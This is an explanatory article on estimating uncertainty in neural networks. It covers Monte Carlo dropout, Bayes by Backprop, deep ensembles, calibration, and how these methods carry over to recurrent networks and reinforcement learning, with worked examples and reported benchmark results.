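# Uncertainty estimation in recurrent networks and reinforcement learning, and its use in safe decisions

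## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means measuring how far a user can rely on a model's prediction. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets these weights so that the function's outputs match a body of examples. Once trained, the network returns an output for any input, so a classifier that learned from handwritten digits will assign a photograph of a dog to one of the ten digits. An engineer who wants a robot to slow down near obstacles, or a clinic that wants doubtful scans to go to a radiologist, needs a sign that an output is probably wrong as well as the output itself.

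Researchers first developed methods for estimating uncertainty in feedforward networks, which map one input to one output and keep no memory between inputs. They later adapted them to recurrent networks, which carry memory along a sequence, and to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. Most of the vocabulary comes from the work on feedforward networks.

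### Chance and ignorance

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in neural networks, usually called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in the observations, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. For example, a person who has tossed a coin ten thousand times has a very good estimate of how often it lands heads but still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge. A person holding an unfamiliar bent coin also has this kind of uncertainty, because they don't know how often it lands heads. A neural network has it when the training data leave many settings of the weights plausible, and more data would narrow the range.

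A standard classifier captures at best the first of these. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so the results are positive and add up to one, like probabilities. People often read the largest as the network's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, say this is a mistake and illustrate it with a sketch of a two-class problem. A score that rises across the range of the training data may keep rising outside it, and softmax turns a large score into a probability near 1. In the sketch, the classifier assigns a point far from every training example to class 1 with probability 1.

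Other functions would have fitted the same data equally well but given different outputs at that point. Suppose that, with two classes, three of them give log-odds of 6, 1 and −4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.998, 0.73 and 0.02. A user with only the first network sees near-certainty, but the average of the three is 0.58. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the problem as a single output that captures aleatoric uncertainty but no epistemic uncertainty.

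Averaging over every plausible setting of the weights, instead of three, gives the predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\;p(w\mid \mathcal D)\,dw$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $w$ is one complete setting of the weights, and $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$, the posterior, is how plausible that setting is given the data. A network with a probability distribution over its weights is called a Bayesian neural network. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) compare the integral to an ensemble of uncountably many networks, and add that nobody can compute it for a network of practical size. Practical methods instead average over a few samples of $w$, and differ mainly in how they obtain the samples.

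### Three ways to get the samples

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation comes from dropout, a technique first used to reduce overfitting. During training, dropout sets a random fraction of the network's units to zero on each pass, and engineers normally switch it off afterward. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The user runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with a new random set of units at zero each time, and takes the mean of the $T$ outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty. For regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to that variance to account for observation noise.

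Their justification is that ordinary dropout training already approximates Bayesian inference. In effect, it minimises the divergence between a distribution over weight matrices with randomly zeroed columns and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model of functions. Each pass with some units set to zero then counts as one sample from an approximate posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a 1 through twelve positions and ran each version through a digit classifier 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax output for the winning class could be high on a single pass, but it ranged over nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1 across passes. They suggest that a system should ask a person for the label when its output varies this much.

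The method requires no change to the training of a network that already uses dropout. At run time it needs $T$ passes, which can run in parallel. The two researchers used 1,000 passes to draw their figures and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists three limitations: the approximation is crude, it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and it depends on the dropout rate and the architecture. The original experiments already showed a sign of the dependence on architecture. On a series of atmospheric CO₂ measurements, a network with one common type of unit (ReLU) gave a spread that kept growing with distance from the data, while with another type (tanh) the spread stayed bounded. Critics also object that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate, which matters most for exploration.

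Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, learns a distribution for each weight directly. In place of one number, the network stores a mean $\mu$ and a parameter $\rho$ that fixes a standard deviation $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$. A training step draws standard normal noise $\epsilon$, forms the weights $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, runs the network with them, and then adjusts $\mu$ and $\rho$ to lower the quantity

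$$\log q(w\mid\mu,\rho)-\log P(w)-\log P(\mathcal D\mid w)$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $P(w)$ a prior, the assumption about the weights before any data. The last term rewards fit to the data. The first two, averaged over draws, penalise a learned distribution for departing from the prior, so a weight that the data barely constrain can keep a wide distribution. To predict, one draws several sets of weights and averages the outputs.

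This doubles the number of parameters, and each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 1,200 units per layer, Blundell and colleagues report a test error of 1.32 per cent, compared with 1.36 per cent for dropout. That result depended on a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow bell curve. With a single bell curve the error was 2.04 per cent, worse than the 1.88 per cent for a network with no safeguard against overfitting. On a toy regression problem, the method's uncertainty band widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network's variance there fell to zero.

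Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty without an explicit posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train $M$ networks of the same design, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and the spread among them, called ensemble disagreement, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For regression, each network outputs a variance as well as a mean, so that the noise can differ from input to input. An older statistical method, resampling, trains each network on data drawn with replacement. A resample of a large dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

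An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ complete training runs, $M$ times the parameters and $M$ passes per prediction. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long at inference as a single Monte Carlo dropout model. Ensembling improves accuracy as well as the uncertainty estimate. On ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 with five and 18.7 with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. They also trained on MNIST digits and tested on images of letters, where any confident answer is a mistake. Dropout gave some letters a digit label with high confidence. The ensemble's probabilities spread out much more as networks were added.

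Ensembles have kept this lead. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, finds that Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. It repeats an explanation from 2020 that the usual Bayesian approximations stay close to one good solution, although a large network has many, separated by regions of poor fit. Networks started separately reach different solutions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) likewise says that ensembles are widely considered the strongest practical baseline. However, disagreement within an ensemble can reveal only errors on which its members differ. Five networks with the same design and the same gap in their data may well give the same wrong answer.

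### Splitting the variance

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the division into chance and ignorance takes two lines of algebra. Let $y$ be 1 if a robot collides and 0 if it does not, and let $p_w$ be the collision probability from the network with weights $w$. Under that one network the variance of $y$ is $p_w(1-p_w)$. Under the average over networks, $\bar p$, it is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Subtracting and adding the mean of $p_w^2$ gives

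$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\big(\mathbb E[p_w]-\mathbb E[p_w^2]\big)+\big(\mathbb E[p_w^2]-\bar p^2\big)=\underbrace{\mathbb E[p_w(1-p_w)]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_w)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Five networks that give collision probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.4:

| Network | $p_w$ | Chance, $p_w(1-p_w)$ | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
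| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.132 | 0.108 |

The two averages add up to the total, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Five networks that all give 0.4 have the same mean and total, but all of their uncertainty comes from chance. More data of the same kind would probably not change their estimate. In the first case, some of the networks must be badly wrong, and more data could show which.

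*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops this form and extends it to many classes by treating each class as its own yes-or-no question and adding up the results. Depeweg and colleagues give the general version for any numerical outcome, the law of total variance, in which the two terms are the average of the networks' variances and the variance of their means. They also give a version that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In this version, the epistemic part is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the single networks. For the five networks above, disagreement is 36 per cent of the total when measured with entropy and 45 per cent when measured with variance, so the proportions are partly a matter of convention. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers variance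 because the entropy version violates some axioms one would want such a measure to satisfy.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether it is useful to separate epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty. They generated data from a curve whose noise varied by region, with many samples in some regions and few in others, and used a model's uncertainty to choose further samples. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where samples were scarce. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions because it was also high where the data were noisy. After 150 rounds, the model trained on samples chosen by epistemic uncertainty predicted held-out data better than the one trained on samples chosen by total uncertainty, with a log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92 (higher is better). On a second problem, where the two quantities had much the same shape, the gain was negligible.

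The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has its critics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way view is too simple and that researchers use it in different ways. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites work from 2024 that questions whether the two parts separate cleanly in high-capacity networks. The strongest result is a theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), proved by constructing a case in which a hidden fact, as uncertain as a fair coin, determines the answer. The uncertainty involves no chance, but no amount of data from the situations in which the model operates bears on that fact. A single observation of another kind reveals it. Defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data could reduce is therefore safe only if the definition specifies which data. With that addition,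 the variance split is still a useful calculation. It measures disagreement among the networks being used, and how well this disagreement reflects ignorance depends on how those networks were produced.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives a collision a probability of 0.4, a collision follows 40 per cent of the time. One can check calibration directly by grouping predictions into bins by stated probability, then comparing the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of about 0.9 and 75 are right, the gap in that bin is about 0.15. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is called the expected calibration error.

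Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Researchers therefore also use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. One is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Another is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If collisions happen 40 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and an overconfident forecast of 0.1 has one of 0.33.

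Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a third test that is closer to practical use. They accept only predictions above a chosen confidence, assuming a person or a simpler model would handle the rest, and plot accuracy as the threshold rises. On a mixture of digits and letters, Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, while the ensemble was far more accurate. The letters are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in training, and good calibration on digits doesn't guarantee good calibration on letters. Calibration also can't distinguish the two sets of five networks, since both give 0.4.

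### Memory and action

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with its hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a vector that summarizes the sequence so far, to produce a new hidden state $h_t$. In a simple case, $h_t=\tanh(x_tW+h_{t-1}U+b)$. The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and gates that control it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

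$$c_t=f\circ c_{t-1}+i\circ g,\qquad h_t=o\circ\tanh(c_t)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies vectors element by element. The network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ afresh at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old cell survives; the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate content $g$ enters; the output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 leaves 12 per cent of an entry after twenty steps, and one that stays at 1 preserves it whole. Many researchers believed that dropout noise inside this loop would grow over a long sequence and drown the signal.

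Reinforcement learning adds an agent that chooses actions. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard formal setup. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with some probability. The agent chooses actions by a rule called a policy, and its goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that usually makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives this expected sum from a given state onwards, and the Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, gives it for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms train a network for $Q$ toward the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. This is called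 a bootstrapped target, and it is unrelated to the resampling method that statisticians call the bootstrap.

Often the agent does not observe the full state, just as a poker player cannot see the other hands. Under such partial observability, the agent has to combine evidence from many observations, which a recurrent network can do in its hidden state. Lockwood and Si count incomplete observation as aleatoric, since no amount of training lets an agent see through the "fog of war" that hides enemy units in the game StarCraft II. But a player can reveal those units by sending a scout. Hidden information of this kind therefore looks more like the case in the 2026 theorem, where one observation of the right sort resolves uncertainty that no amount of ordinary data can.

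### Two difficulties

Errors compound over time. An agent may learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, and feed the model its own outputs to produce a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps. If each step adds an error of one unit and the dynamics also stretch existing errors by 10 per cent, the rollout is off by about 57 units after twenty steps, not 20. Uncertainty also does not simply add up across steps, because every step uses the same, possibly wrong, weights. Suppose the robot with the five networks faces the same hazard twice. If the steps are treated as independent, each with a collision probability of 0.4, the chance of two safe passages is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead one of the five networks is right and stays right, the chance is the average of $(1-p_w)^2$, which is 0.468. The difference of 0.108 is exactly the disagreement term.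 For the five networks that all give 0.4, the difference is zero.

The agent's choices also determine what data it gets. Blundell and colleagues point out that an agent never learns what reward an untried action would have brought, and they show the consequence in a task where the agent chooses whether to eat mushrooms from a catalogue. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points. Eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half the time and earns 5 otherwise, an average loss of 15. Declining earns nothing. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, so it collected no evidence about eating. It then began to eat and did well. The researchers attribute this to a side effect of how the network generalises, in which training on one action also shifts its estimates for others.

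## How are uncertainty methods carried over to recurrent networks?

Monte Carlo dropout requires a network that trains well with dropout, and for several years recurrent networks did not. The problem was in the recurrent connections, which carry the hidden state from one step to the next. In 2013, Pachitariu and Sahani found that noise in these connections made their language models unstable, so they added noise only where the network turns its hidden state into a prediction. A year later, Pham and colleagues concluded from work on handwriting recognition that dropout on the recurrent connections disrupts a network's ability to model sequences. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals then published what became the standard method, which applies dropout to the inputs and outputs of the LSTM but not to its recurrent connections.

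Gal and Ghahramani, who review this work, object that leaving dropout off the recurrent weights gives those weights no protection against overfitting. It also makes the uncertainty estimate incomplete, because Monte Carlo dropout treats any weight without dropout as known exactly, and the recurrent weights control what information the network carries from one time step to the next.

### One draw of weights for the whole sequence

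Earlier researchers had found their rules by trial and error. Gal and Ghahramani started from the Bayesian reading of dropout and worked out what it implies for a network that uses the same weights again and again. Let $f_h^{w}$ be the function that updates the hidden state and $f_y^{w}$ the function that produces the output after the last step $T$. The log-probability of the correct answer $y$, written out in full, is

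$$\log p\Big(y\;\Big|\;f_y^{w}\big(f_h^{w}(x_T,f_h^{w}(\dots f_h^{w}(x_1,h_0)\dots))\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $w$ appears at every level of this expression and always means the same set of weights. Bayesian training needs the average of the expression over a distribution $q(w)$, which one estimates by drawing a single set of weights $\hat w$ and evaluating the expression with it. A single draw supplies one value of $w$, which has to go into all the slots. With a separate draw $\hat w_i$ for each of $N$ training sequences, the quantity to minimise is

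$$\mathcal L\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_i\mid f_y^{\hat w_i}(h_{i,T})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

where $h_{i,T}$ is the final hidden state that $\hat w_i$ produces. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior $p(w)$.

Dropout comes in through the choice of $q$. Gal and Ghahramani give each row $w_k$ of a weight matrix a mixture of two narrow bell curves,

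$$q(w_k)=\delta\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)+(1-\delta)\,\mathcal N(m_k,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $\delta$ is the dropout probability and $m_k$ is the row that training adjusts. When $\sigma$ is small, a draw gives either almost zero or almost $m_k$. Setting row $k$ to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so a draw of weights amounts to a dropout mask, the list of units that are off. One draw per sequence therefore means the same mask at every time step. The KL term reduces, approximately, to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. A programmer who already uses dropout and weight decay has only to stop changing the mask between steps and to extend it to the recurrent connections.

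People also justify dropout as averaging over many thinned networks, but Gal and Ghahramani note that this view leaves open whether the thinned network may change halfway through a sequence.

A recurrent unit is much more likely to retain a value over many steps if one dropout mask is shared across the sequence than if a new mask is drawn at each step. Suppose a unit passes its value to itself at each step, and dropout keeps the unit with probability 0.5. With a new mask at each step, a value from twenty steps back survives only if the unit is kept twenty times in a row, which has probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. With a shared mask, there is only one draw, so the probability is 0.5. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, the probabilities are 1.2 per cent and 80 per cent. The loss is less extreme in practice because a real network spreads information over many units, and an LSTM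 also carries it in its cell. Even so, a shared mask gives the network something stable to learn, because the units that remain can carry information through the whole sequence.

Fresh masks also imply that the weights change at random from step to step, whereas a shared mask implies that they are fixed but unknown. The robot that faces the same hazard twice is an example of the second case, because one of its five networks is right throughout.

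### The masked LSTM

In an LSTM, each of the three gates and the candidate content $g$ has one weight matrix for the input and one for the previous hidden state. If a single large matrix $W$ holds all eight, the masked update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} i\\ f\\ o\\ g\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{sigm}\\ \mathrm{sigm}\\ \mathrm{sigm}\\ \tanh\end{pmatrix}\left(\begin{pmatrix}x_t\circ z_x\\ h_{t-1}\circ z_h\end{pmatrix}\cdot W\right)$$

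Here $z_x$ and $z_h$ are vectors of zeros and ones, drawn once per sequence, and sigm maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The cell and hidden state then follow from the gates as before. Zaremba and colleagues use the same equation but draw a new $z_x$ at each step and omit $z_h$.

Gal and Ghahramani call this the tied form, because dropout removes the same inputs from every gate. In the untied form, each gate keeps its own matrices and can have its own masks, so a unit may be dropped for the forget gate but kept for the input gate. The two forms compute the same function without dropout, but with dropout they represent different distributions over the weights and give different predictions. The uncertainty estimate therefore depends partly on how a programmer arranges the matrices, a choice that cannot be made from the data.

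The same reasoning applies to the table of word embeddings, which turns each word into a vector and is the largest layer in most language applications. Dropping a row of this table removes that word everywhere in the sequence, so in "the dog and the cat", either both occurrences of "the" are dropped or neither is.

The derivation assumes only that the network applies the same weights at every step. It therefore holds for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, as well as for the LSTM itself, and should hold for newer state-space sequence models that reuse their weights in this way. The quality of the resulting estimates has to be tested by experiment.

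### What the first results measured

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on the Penn Treebank, a collection of nearly 900,000 words, where the network learns to predict the next word. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the actual next word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing among 100 equally likely words.

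Their largest network, with two layers of 1,500 units, reached a test perplexity of 73.4, compared with 78.4 for the recipe of Zaremba and colleagues. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the best result for a single model at the time. Some of the improvement came from averaging 1,000 passes with different masks, since one pass with the average weights gave 75.2. Without dropout, going from 650 to 1,500 units per layer raised perplexity from 121.7 to 127.4, a sign of overfitting, but with shared masks in the untied form, the same change lowered it from 78.6 to 73.4. An average over ten such networks matched the result for which Zaremba and colleagues had needed 38.

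The approach closest to theirs, which Moon and colleagues devised for speech recognition, also repeats a mask over time but applies it to the LSTM's cell. At the smaller model size, it had a perplexity of 97.0, worse than the 82.7 achieved without dropout on the recurrent connections, so sharing the mask over time is evidently not enough by itself.

In a second experiment, networks had to predict reviewers' scores from 5,000 film reviews. The LSTM with shared masks was the only LSTM that did not overfit. Shared masks did less well with GRUs, where a plain network that stopped training after its second pass through the data had the lowest test error.

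These experiments concern overfitting. Perplexity is the logarithmic scoring rule in another form, so it rewards good probabilities, but it can't show whether the passes disagree more when the network is wrong. Gal and Ghahramani left assessing uncertainty in these LSTMs to future research.

*Recoding latent sentence representations*, a master's thesis by Ulmer (2019), describes how to estimate uncertainty with such a language model. Each pass keeps its own dropout masks and hidden state throughout the text. The method averages the passes' distributions over the next word and uses the entropy of that average as the uncertainty estimate. This estimate includes uncertainty due to chance, since several words are reasonable after "she ordered a cup of". Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes leaves the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

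### Learning a distribution for each weight

The next method applied to recurrent networks was Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. In *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) sample one set of weights $\theta$ and use it at every time step, for the reason Gal and Ghahramani had given. They then had to decide how much to scale the KL term.

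A recurrent network uses each weight $T$ times in a sequence of length $T$, but the weight is still one random quantity, so the penalty applies once. The difficulty is that a training text is far too long to process in one piece. Truncated backpropagation through time, the standard remedy, cuts it into segments and updates the weights after each one. The hidden state passes from one segment to the next, while the calculation of gradients stops at the cut. If there are $B$ minibatches (groups of sequences that the network processes together) and $C$ segments in each, Fortunato and colleagues minimise, for each segment,

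$$-\mathbb E_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(y^{(b,c)}\mid\theta,x^{(b,c)},s_{\text{prev}})\big]+\frac{1}{BC}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where $s_{\text{prev}}$ is the state inherited from the previous segment. With 50 minibatches of 100 segments, each update carries a five-thousandth of the penalty. If each one carried the full amount, the prior would count 5,000 times too heavily and the data would hardly move the weights.

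In theory, one draw of the weights covers the whole text. During training, however, Fortunato and colleagues draw new weights for every minibatch of segments, so each draw covers only one segment of a text. The network's state carries over from one segment to the next, so the state that enters a segment was computed with earlier weights.

Random draws also make the gradients noisy, which slows learning. To reduce the noise the researchers introduced posterior sharpening, which moves each draw towards values that suit the current minibatch. The steps are as follows:

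1. Draw provisional weights $\varphi$ from the learned distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the current minibatch at $\varphi$.
3. Draw the final weights $\theta$ from a narrow bell curve centred on $\varphi-\eta\circ g$, where $\eta$ is a learned step size for each weight.
4. Update $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\eta$.

This uses the correct answers to choose the weights that will predict those answers, so the objective includes a charge for it. The prior for $\theta$ is a bell curve of the same width $\sigma_0$ centred on $\varphi$, and the divergence between the two curves works out as

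$$\sum_j \frac{(\eta_j g_j)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

With $\sigma_0=0.02$, the value the researchers chose, moving one weight by 0.02 incurs a penalty of 0.5 units of log-probability. Sharpening helps only where it improves the fit by more than the penalty. At test time the user can either predict with $\varphi$ alone or sharpen and add the penalty to the score, in which case the reported perplexity is an upper bound.

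On the Penn Treebank, with 650 units per layer, the method reached a test perplexity of 75.5, and at most 74.8 with sharpening, compared with 78.6 for the best shared-mask dropout result at that size. After one pass through the training data, perplexity was 258 without sharpening and 227 with it. The researchers also trained an image-captioning network this way, and its score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, rose from 89.8 to 96.0. They cited other architectures that had already reached a perplexity of 70.9, and did not claim to have the best language model at the time.

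The 75.5 comes from a single pass with every weight at its mean. Predictions improved with more samples, but Fortunato and colleagues found no significant advantage over the mean, so they used the mean for convenience. The benefit therefore came from training under uncertainty, since they did not use the learned spread when predicting for the published score. The spread did help identify weights that could be removed. When they ranked the weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and removed the lowest 80 per cent, validation perplexity barely changed. In their one direct test of uncertainty, on English text with the word order reversed, the certainty of their network's predictions fell more than that of a Monte Carlo dropout network.

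### Sampling with noisy training

A different approach skips the approximate distribution and collects sets of weights during training. Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, whose update is

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\tilde f_{t-1}+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\,\xi_t$$

The first two terms are ordinary gradient descent, with step size $\eta_t$ and a gradient $\tilde f$ estimated from a minibatch. The third adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ to every weight, which keeps the weights moving where gradient descent alone would settle at one good solution. The method depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient step. At a step size of 0.01, the gradient is multiplied by 0.01 and the noise by 0.14. At 0.0001, the multipliers are 0.0001 and 0.014. The noise therefore comes to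 dominate as the steps shrink, and under suitable conditions the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

The user saves a copy of the weights at intervals and later averages the copies' predictions. On the Penn Treebank, Gan and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data and saved a copy every half pass after the first four, which gave 72 copies. Twenty copies spaced across the whole run were enough for perplexity to settle. When they used consecutive copies, they needed the first 30 or the last 60, presumably because neighbouring copies are similar.

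Sampling lowered perplexity from 113.5 to 108.6 in a network with 200 units per layer, but raised it from 127.7 to 131.4 in one with 1,500. In the larger network, sampling helped only when combined with dropout, reaching 78.9 compared with 80.9 for dropout alone. That is considerably worse than Gal and Ghahramani's 73.4, but the comparison is only a rough one because Gan and colleagues' own version of the standard recipe also did worse than the published one.

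Gan and colleagues also measured the effects of noise and averaging separately on a small network. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 120.5, and a single copy from noisy training was slightly worse, at 122.1. Averaging copies saved during ordinary training gave 114.9, and averaging copies from noisy training gave 109.4. Roughly half the gain therefore came from averaging alone, which needs no Bayesian theory. In a second test, which sorted questions by topic, averaging alone cut the error from 8.14 to 7.54 per cent, and adding noise cut it by only another 0.06 percentage points.

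The same question-sorting task suggested that the uncertainty estimates could be useful in practice. The 20 copies of the network disagreed widely on two ambiguous questions that the network misclassified. The researchers suggest passing such cases to a person, and leave a more rigorous use of the uncertainty to future work, much as Gal and Ghahramani did.

Ensembles need no new derivation for recurrent networks, because each member processes the whole sequence with its own fixed weights. Ulmer trained LSTMs as anchored ensembles, a Bayesian version of ensembles from Pearce and colleagues (2018). In these, weight decay pulls each member's weights towards their own random point, drawn from the prior, instead of towards zero, so the members continue to differ where the data don't constrain them. Probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances through the network instead of drawing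 samples, also has a recurrent version, which has been used in robotics.

### What each method costs

The methods differ in when they require extra computation. The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank for the two larger network sizes, and training speed as a fraction of the speed without the method.

| Method | Perplexity, 650 units | Perplexity, 1,500 units | Training speed | Numbers stored per weight | Passes behind the reported score |
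|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout outside the loop only | 82.7 | 78.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared masks, tied | 79.0 | 74.1 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Shared masks, untied | 78.6 | 73.4 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Learned weight distributions | 75.5 | no result | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| The same with sharpening | at most 74.8 | no result | 0.4 | 3 | at least 1, plus a gradient |
| Langevin sampling with dropout | 82.7 | 78.9 | about 0.6 | 72 | 72 |

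Different teams measured these speeds against different baselines, and the last one comes from image captioning, so only large differences are informative. In that captioning experiment, testing with Langevin sampling took more than five times as long as testing a dropout network. Gal and Ghahramani expected lower-level code to make the untied form as fast as the tied form, so its slowness is partly due to the programming.

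Shared masks are clearly the least work for someone who already has a dropout-trained LSTM. Gal and Ghahramani used only ten passes per prediction in their film-review experiment, though needing a thousand would rule the method out for most live systems. Memory may matter more than time on a small device, where 72 copies of a network are hard to fit. In a network with learned distributions, most of the weights can be removed after training.

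### Uncertain weights and uncertain states

Every method so far places probabilities on the weights. Once a draw has fixed them, the inputs determine the hidden state completely, and the same text always leads to the same state. Stochastic recurrent models put randomness inside the loop instead. At each step they draw a random quantity $z_t$ that helps to form the next state:

$$z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_{t-1}),\qquad h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t,z_t)$$

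Bayer and Osendorfer (2014) and Chung and colleagues (2015) built early recurrent networks with random latent variables. Even when its weights are known exactly, such a network can reach different states after the same inputs.

Uncertainty about a recurrent network's weights and uncertainty from random noise grow differently over time and are reduced by different evidence. Let the state be a single number that starts at 1, and let the network multiply it by $w$ at each step. If $w$ is known only to be either 0.9 or 1.1, the state after twenty steps is either 0.12 or 6.7. If $w$ is instead exactly 1, but every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the state after twenty steps is 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. More training sequences would reveal the value of $w$ and remove the first spread, but would not reduce the second. An exact measurement of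 the state at step 19 would reduce the second to 0.1, since only one step of noise would remain.

Under partial observability, it matters whether an agent is uncertain about the current state or about its model, because it may need another observation rather than more training. Some reinforcement learning agents plan with recurrent state-space models, which include a random component in their memory to represent uncertainty about the current state.

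Ulmer tried using an LSTM's uncertainty estimates to help it recover from a misleading start to a sentence. After each word, the method estimated the network's uncertainty about the next word, using dropout or an anchored ensemble, and then moved the hidden state a small step in the direction that lowered the estimate. The improvement over an ordinary LSTM was minor, possibly because a network can also lower its uncertainty by becoming more confident in the wrong word.

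### A recent use in structural engineering

Shared-mask dropout is still used. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (Sapkota, Li and Li, 2026) applies it to buildings in earthquakes and high winds. Engineers estimate how often a building will be damaged by simulating it under many possible loads, and each simulation is slow. An LSTM trained on hundreds of these simulations can replace the rest, provided its users know when not to rely on it.

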